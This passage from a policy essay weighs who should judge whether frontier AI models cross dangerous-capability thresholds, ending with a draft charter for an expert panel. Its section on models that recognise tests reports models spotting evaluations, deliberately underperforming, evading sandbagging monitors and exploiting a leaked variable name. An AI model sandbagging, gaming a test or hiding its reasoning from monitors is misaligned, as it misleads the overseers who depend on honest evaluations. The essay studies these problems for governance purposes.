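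A dossier can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because the model remembered old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered.

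OpenAI found another fault in a biology test that asked models to identify the protein that would bind to a target. The test was not supposed to reveal how many of the five candidates would bind, but some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". The leak can't have helped the final model much, since it scored 0%. Reviewers will all miss a fault like this if they see only scores, but they might catch it if they have the full logs.

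Errors in analysis can affect everyone too. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

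The doubling time is more reliable for much the same reason that a trial is. It compares models with one another, so an error that affects all of them largely cancels out. Most capability thresholds describe an absolute level of ability, so a shared error directly distorts the measurement. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research has an advantage because it compares two periods, although ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

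### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it knows someone is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

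This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they think about being tested unprompted or change their behaviour. There is more recent evidence on whether they think about it unprompted. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

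A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this and evade monitors designed to detect it, but tested only cases where the model was instructed to underperform. Apollo had reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex underperformed without being asked to, which is stronger evidence.

Reviewing a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back is a partial remedy, but it may be becoming less reliable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor and has more control over what it reveals there, so finding nothing suspicious in it is now less reassuring. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The checklist still seems useful,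 though it depends on the developer's honesty.

### What could be hidden from the panel

Better tests would not stop a reviewer from favouring a particular company. Clinical trials deal with this kind of bias by hiding which treatment a patient received, and an AI panel could try to hide the commercial stakes, the developer and the model.

The commercial stakes are the easiest to hide from a reviewer, who doesn't need to know the planned launch date, what the safeguards would cost or whether a rival has just released something better. Whoever prepares the dossier could also remove the developer's conclusion, whereas PURSUIT's dossiers still included the hospital's.

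Hiding the developer is much harder, because models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of new texts 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In further tests, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the texts, and well above chance after it summarised them.

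Those models were from 2024, and the newer evidence is weaker. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell which of two models had polished an academic abstract 80% to 90% of the time, but only about 60% of the time with four models. Polishing keeps much of the human author's text, though, so it probably leaves fewer clues. Li and colleagues also found that all the models they tested rated transcripts produced by Claude models as more like real use, even when other models had rewritten the last several messages.

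A human reviewer would probably do worse than a trained classifier. But the experts on a panel may use these models every day, and the results also give clues. Only a few companies build the most advanced models. If a dossier shows a model doing something that no earlier model could do, and one company is known to be preparing a release, a reviewer could guess whose model it is with little need to study the prose.

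The staff who prepare the dossier could replace transcripts with scores and short descriptions, but this would remove evidence of a leaked answer or a remembered flaw. Full logs are more useful than a disguise that may not work. Some rulings can't be disguised at all. For example, any useful dossier about the pace of Anthropic's research would reveal which company it was about.

The panel can check whether blinding worked by asking each reviewer to guess the developer after they have submitted their conclusion. If most of them guess correctly, readers should treat the ruling as unblinded.

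### Older models as decoys

Decoys could make blinding more effective. The panel would receive several dossiers in the same format, one about the new model and the rest about older ones, without knowing which ruling counted. A reviewer who wanted to help a company would have to work out which dossier to be lenient about. Models from the same family would make the best decoys, because their styles are more alike. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right only 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of the same model, though still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

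Using older models as decoys would also show how often the panel makes mistakes, provided people already know whether those models had crossed the threshold. But the new model will often have the highest scores, which would let reviewers identify it. Testers would have to run current tests on the older models, since a reviewer might recognise published results.

The shortage of known cases is a bigger problem. A panel would have to get 29 out of 29 known crossings right before one could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of crossings. When the first model crosses a new threshold, there are no earlier crossings to use, so decoys can reveal only false alarms. The organisers could partly make up for this by planting faults. They might take a model known to have crossed a lower threshold, test it with poor tools or too little time, and see whether the panel notices that the dossier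 is inadequate.

### How likely must a crossing be?

A panel will often be unsure whether a system has crossed the threshold, because it rules only once, its members share errors, and blinding is imperfect. It therefore needs a rule for what to do in that case.

Let p be the probability, in the panel's view, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which means applying stricter safeguards to a model that didn't need them. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing. If the panel rules that the model has crossed, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because the ruling does harm only if it is wrong. If it rules the other way, the expected cost is p × M. Ruling that the model has crossed is the cheaper choice when

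(1 − p) × C < p × M, which rearranges to p > C / (C + M)

Suppose a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A panel that puts the probability of a crossing at 30% should therefore rule for the safeguards, even though it thinks the model has probably not crossed the threshold. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.7 with the safeguards and 2.7 without them.

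The rule can be used even if nobody knows C or M, because it needs only their ratio, and a rough ratio is often enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and advises using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. If a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 25%. If it is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is just under 5%. A panel that puts the probability of a crossing at 30% would make the same ruling in both cases.

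A low cut-off will produce many false alarms. If a panel put the probability at 15% for each of 20 models, it would rule that all 20 had crossed and should expect 17 of those rulings to be wrong. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 9, this is better than missing three real crossings (17 against 27), but developers would understandably complain. They can make false alarms less harmful by preparing safeguards early, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4. M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so weak safeguards justify a higher cut-off.

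The developer should not choose the ratio, because it bears much of the harm from a false alarm while other people bear much of the harm from a missed crossing. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have already done this in aviation, where American rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator could fix the cut-off in the panel's charter, so that the panel would have no reason to consider the developer's losses.

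The cut-off also changes how a panel should vote. If three reviewers each think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and they vote on whether it has, all three will vote no, even if the cut-off is lower than that. A split vote can also mislead. If three independent reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, and a crossing seemed as likely as not beforehand, one yes vote and two no votes still leave a 20% chance that the model has crossed. The charter should require each reviewer to give a probability, and the panel should compare the median with the cut-off.

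This would have mattered for Anthropic's models of July 2026. METR thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the research threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. With a 10% cut-off, a panel of those researchers might well have ruled that the models had crossed it.

A low cut-off is demanding because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold were 24 hours, the best estimate would be half of it, but treating the interval as a rough probability distribution would still put the chance that the model had crossed it at about 20%, above a 10% cut-off.

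Harder tests would narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Newer tests have not solved the problem. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

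Suppose a panel starts with a 30% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and will rule that it has not if the probability falls below 10%. The panel runs a test that detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and never raises a false alarm. The test does not detect the ability, so the probability drops to about 4%, and the panel rules that the model has not crossed. But if there is a one-in-five chance that a capable model would recognise the test and hold back, the test detects only 72% of capable models. The same result then leaves the probability at nearly 11%, which is above the cut-off and would reverse the ruling.

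## Five possible judges compared

At least five kinds of judge could apply a cut-off like this. The developer could keep the job while an outsider publishes a review of its rulings. A standing panel of experts could rule under a charter, or a private verifier under a government licence. A government agency could also rule, either acting alone or needing a court's approval before it restricts a model.

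### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss each judge

A developer that rules on its own models appoints, pays and can dismiss everyone who takes part in the decision. It also has a lot of influence over the outside reviewer, who needs access and often money or computing power from the developer. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. A reviewer that needs this kind of help from the companies it reviews can't easily risk a dispute with them.

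No standing panel rules on AI thresholds yet. The closest equivalent is the EU's scientific panel, which can only raise an alert. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it in June 2026. Someone other than the developers would need to appoint a panel with the power to rule. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Such a body could also appoint the panel, pay it from a levy on all large developers, and dismiss members only for reasons listed in the charter.

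A licensed verifier answers to both the developer and the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer would choose its verifier and could later replace it. Only the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could revoke the verifier's licence.

The government appoints an agency's leaders, and taxpayers usually fund the agency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce, who could block models, appoint the Under Secretary, who would supervise the verifiers and answer to the Secretary. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a different bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would ban developers from releasing them without taking part in the testing, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

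Federal judges hold office for life, so neither the developer nor the government can dismiss one over an unwelcome ruling. But a court can rule only on the cases the agency brings. Anthropic's draft bill uses this design, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have considered it too. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the nonprofit Fathom, describes what was apparently the sponsors' earlier draft, in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model.

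### Private verifiers and the risk of leniency

Private verification has made more progress in American legislatures than any other way of judging AI from outside. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Fathom later turned a similar idea from the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which companies that pass earn a mark of trust and a clearer legal position.

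Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's legislature then passed SB 813, which gives the state until January 2028 to certify organisations that can test advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the framework into law in September, along with a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Virginia has only ordered a study, due on 1 November under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.

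Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than any agency and can update their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Some people would rather fund the government's own testers, and Fathom replies that the tests don't exist yet, which is largely true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made the same point about OpenAI's published plan for federal rules, whose evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits depend on methods that nobody has developed. But the lack of tests is a stronger argument for paying people to invent them than for letting those people certify models in the meantime.

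The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Daniel King, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks reputation will keep verifiers honest, since no developer wants one known for being "slow or incompetent" or for charging more. But a developer has much less reason to want a strict verifier than a fast, cheap one. King's better argument is that a verifier can lose its licence for biased or shoddy work.

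The problem would remain even if every verifier were honest, because the developer can choose among them. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of three competent verifiers has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A verifier chosen at random would have a 20% chance of missing the crossing. If the developer knew beforehand how each would rule, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that it could find at least one that would miss the crossing. With five verifiers, the chance would be 67%. A real developer could not predict the rulings this well, but it would learn something from each verifier's past reports.

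The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against lenient verifiers. A verifier would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, it would lose the licence only after someone noticed the failure, possibly after a disaster. Victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct.

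AI Frontiers would replace this system with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses a developer's risk loses money by underestimating it. This gives the assessor a better incentive, but the insurer also needs to know what it is insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. CSIS is mostly discussing businesses that use AI. A developer could show an insurer more, but the insurer would still need somebody to judge what the model can do.

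A simpler remedy is for the licensing authority to assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund. This would preserve the verifiers' expertise while stopping the developer from choosing among them. Verifiers appointed this way would differ little from a standing panel.

### The same questions for each judge

The table uses Anthropic's current policy for the developer, the FRONTIER Act for the verifier and the agency, and Anthropic's draft bill for the court. The panel's column follows the draft charter at the end of the section.

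| Question | Developer with outside review | Expert panel | Licensed verifier | Agency | Agency with court approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who refers cases? | The developer | The developer must; evaluators, staff and regulators may | The verifier reports at least every six months | A verifier, within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk, or the agency itself | The agency petitions the court |
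| Who owns the definition? | The developer | The panel | The developer, within official minimum rules | Congress, which defines harm but not capability | Congress, in the same way |
| Who assembles the dossier? | The developer | Embedded evaluators | The verifier, from unredacted records | The agency | The agency |
| What does the judge not see? | Nothing hidden | Commercial stakes, the developer's conclusion and, where possible, its name | Nothing hidden | Nothing hidden | Nothing hidden |
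| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, but it also judges its own case | The developer, once the probability passes a fixed cut-off | No fixed rule for a crossing | The agency | The agency |
| How do disputes end? | The chief executive and a senior colleague decide | New members rule again | The Under Secretary can order another assessment | A hearing inside the agency, then a court | The court decides |
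| What becomes public? | A redacted report and any reviewer's comments | The ruling, reasons, probabilities and a list of redactions | A summary and a redacted report | Final orders, but not provisional ones | The court's decision, in most cases |
| What happens while a ruling is pending? | The developer chooses | The stricter safeguards apply | The developer may release the model | The agency can suspend the model for up to 45 days | The model stays available unless the court steps in |

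Of these judges, only the panel would work blind, although the Department of Energy bill does call for "blind model evaluations" where feasible.

The verifier, agency and court would rule on whether a risk is acceptable or imminent, so a country that chose any of them would still need someone to rule on whether a system has crossed a capability threshold.

### One model before all five judges

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may have crossed a threshold for attacking well-defended computer systems. In the developer's tests, the model failed against every well-defended target. An outside evaluator gave it more time and saw one success, but that target may have lacked some of its usual protections. The developer estimates a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and the evaluator estimates 60%.

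If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%. Both estimates are well above that, so the developer and the evaluator should agree on the ruling even though they disagree about the model. Their disagreement affects the ruling only if the cut-off is between 30% and 60%, meaning a missed crossing does 0.7 to 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Few people would choose a ratio that low for a model that might be able to break into a power grid. Whoever sets the burden of proof may therefore have more influence on the ruling than whoever estimates the probability.

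*The developer.* Under the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, the developer could not show that its model was below the threshold, because a 30% chance of a crossing would be far too high. But a developer that asked only whether a crossing was more likely than not would rule that the model had not crossed and release it with ordinary safeguards. The ruling would stand even if the evaluator published its estimate of 60%, perhaps months later.

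*The expert panel.* Three members read the dossier and privately write down 35%, 40% and 55%. The median is 40%, so the panel rules that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer can fairly object that this is probably a false alarm, and it asks for another test. Suppose the new test detects the ability in 90% of models that have it, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing in this model. The panel's 40% drops to about 6%, so it reverses its ruling. The developer's 30% would have dropped to 4%, and the evaluator's 60% to 13%, which is still above the cut-off. All three estimates were above the cut-off before the test, so the choice between them affected the ruling only afterwards.

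*The licensed verifier.* A verifier might well find the ordinary safeguards adequate if it shared the developer's view, but would probably recommend stricter ones if it shared the evaluator's. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. The developer could sell the model in the meantime, unless the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary of Commerce acted on it.

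*The agency.* The FRONTIER Act sets no probability, so the outcome would depend heavily on the Secretary, who could suspend the model at 30% or leave it alone at 60%. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. No court could lift the provisional order during that time, except on a constitutional claim. A final order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

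*The agency with court approval.* The Commerce Department would struggle to prove to a judge that the risk is imminent, because a 60% chance that a model can break into hardened systems does not mean a 60% chance that someone is about to use it that way. The developer's experts would also argue that the chance of the model having this ability is 30%. The department would probably lose, or decide not to bring the case.

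In this example, only the panel is certain to apply the cut-off, because its charter sets one. Any of the other judges could adopt the same cut-off, but a developer could later drop it, and the bills don't currently contain one.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and the shortage of experts

The panel looks good partly because nobody has tried it. It would cost more than letting developers rule, though probably not much by the industry's standards. If it made 20 rulings a year at $2 million each, mostly for new tests, it would cost $40 million a year. That is nearly three times the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, but a tenth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend each year on evaluation.

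Delay would harm developers more. A month is a long time in a competitive market, and a panel that always took longer than promised would give developers a fair reason to ignore it. The panel therefore needs a deadline, and developers need to have the stricter safeguards ready before they refer a model. They can then release the model on time with the safeguards on, and remove them if the panel rules in their favour. This doesn't help when crossing the threshold means halting development, as it does at OpenAI's Critical level. In those cases, the developer should refer the model at an earlier warning threshold, while it is still in training.

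Secrecy is a problem for every outside judge, but a small panel can limit the number of people who see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Such summaries would be risky in a threshold ruling because they could leave out a decisive log. For classified evidence, the panel would need some members with security clearances.

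The shortage of independent experts is the most serious objection. With three members on each case, a panel of 12 could make 20 rulings a year if each member took five cases. But if the 12 were evenly divided among hacking, biology and automated AI research, each field would have only four members. If two of the four had conflicts of interest in a case, it would be one member short, so the panel would need deputies.

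The EU has appointed 60 experts to advise the Commission, which suggests that a panel could find enough people, although ruling on models would take more time and a wider range of skills. King expects verifiers to recruit insurance industry veterans, government safety institute staff and engineers who have left the major AI companies. The engineers would know the most about the models, but many may still own shares in their former employers. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were, so its sponsors evidently expect some difficulty.

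An expert with shares in a developer could design a test or answer the panel's questions in writing, as long as somebody without such ties made the ruling. Hospital doctors have a similar role in clinical trials. They can't serve on a committee that judges their own patients, but they supply much of the evidence. Ties to a rival developer should also disqualify someone from the panel, because the rival gains if the model is delayed.

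### A draft charter

A law could impose the following charter, or several developers could adopt it by contract. The figures are starting points.

1. **Members.** The appointing body chooses 12 members and six deputies for single terms of four years, and draws three by lot for each case. It may dismiss a member only for misconduct, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict. Members may have no financial or advisory ties to any developer during their term or for two years before and after it. All large developers pay a levy, whether or not they have a case. These terms follow the clinical definition of independence from 2022, with the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

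2. **Definitions.** Developers may propose thresholds, but the panel approves the wording and interprets it. Until the panel answers a question about wording, the stricter reading applies. Changes cover only models that the developer has not begun to test. EXCEL shows how much a sponsor can gain from a definition, and OpenAI's reading of its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex shows why someone else should interpret it. The panel reviews every threshold once a year, because Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, were right to warn that fast progress can make a whole measure obsolete as well as the number attached to it.

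3. **Referral.** A developer must refer any model that reaches a preset warning score or is clearly more capable than the last one it referred. Evaluators, employees and regulators may also refer a model, and the panel may call one in. RECORD's committee never saw eight patients whom it should have reviewed, whereas PURSUIT's computer search did not depend on doctors to report a case.

4. **Dossier.** Embedded evaluators assemble the evidence, including complete logs and abandoned tests. The panel can search the logs and order new tests. Duke could not recover events that RECORD's hospitals had failed to record, and a panel that relied only on Irregular's tests of Astra would have missed the attacks that OpenAI's experts drew out.

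5. **Blinding.** Staff remove the launch date, the cost of the safeguards and the developer's own conclusion before members read the dossier. They also hide the developer's name if they can do so without removing useful evidence. Each member guesses the developer afterwards, and the panel publishes how many were right. The trials that compared blinded with unblinded assessors are the reason for this clause.

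6. **Burden of proof.** A regulator, or the appointing body if there is no regulator, fixes a cut-off for each threshold. Members write down their probabilities before they discuss the case, and the panel compares the median with the cut-off. When a threshold covers expected progress, as Anthropic's does for automated research, members give separate figures for what has happened and what they forecast.

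7. **Interim safeguards and deadline.** The stricter safeguards apply from the day of referral. The panel rules within 30 days and may extend this once, by another 30, to finish a test. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from a provisional to a definite ruling on Astra. In an emergency, the government can order a pause immediately, but the panel must then rule by the same deadline and publish its answer, so that nobody has to guess at the reasons as they did with Claude Fable 5.

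8. **Errors and second rulings.** Anyone may report a suspected error. If the panel finds one, it repeats every test that the error could have affected and publishes the old and new results together. The developer, the evaluators and the regulator may each request one re-adjudication, by three members who have not seen the first ruling. Developers keep the model and all the evidence for five years. Amgen's query in CodeBreaK 200 led to a rereading of patients from only one treatment group, and PLATO never had a second reading at all.

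9. **Publication.** The panel publishes its ruling, reasons, methods and individual probabilities, without attaching members' names to them. The developer has five days to correct factual errors but may not edit the conclusions. It may redact only trade secrets, security details and dangerous information, and the panel states whether its ruling depends on anything redacted. METR's reports on Anthropic show why readers need that statement.

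10. **Effect.** A ruling that a model has crossed obliges the developer to apply the safeguards attached to the threshold. The panel does not decide whether to release the model, just as PURSUIT's committee did not decide whether to approve the drug. A negative ruling lapses if the developer substantially changes the model or the tools it can use.

11. **Withdrawal.** A developer that joined by contract must give a year's notice before leaving, and may not withdraw a model that it has already referred. Anthropic was able to cancel part of METR's assessment halfway through.

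Developers would probably object most to the interim safeguards, since these cost money even when the panel later rules in the developer's favour. The panel could reduce that cost by ruling first on cases where the safeguards are most expensive. But if interim safeguards weren't required, a developer could release its model on the day of referral and sell it without them for a month or two. It would then gain from every delay, including delays it caused by handing over its logs slowly.

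Contracts alone would leave another gap, because a developer could refuse to join. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A panel joined only by the most careful developers would carry some of that risk, since it would slow them down while their competitors kept ruling on their own systems. Congress could close the gap by having the FRONTIER Act's rules for developers' frameworks also require that the ruling be made by someone the developer neither chose nor paid.
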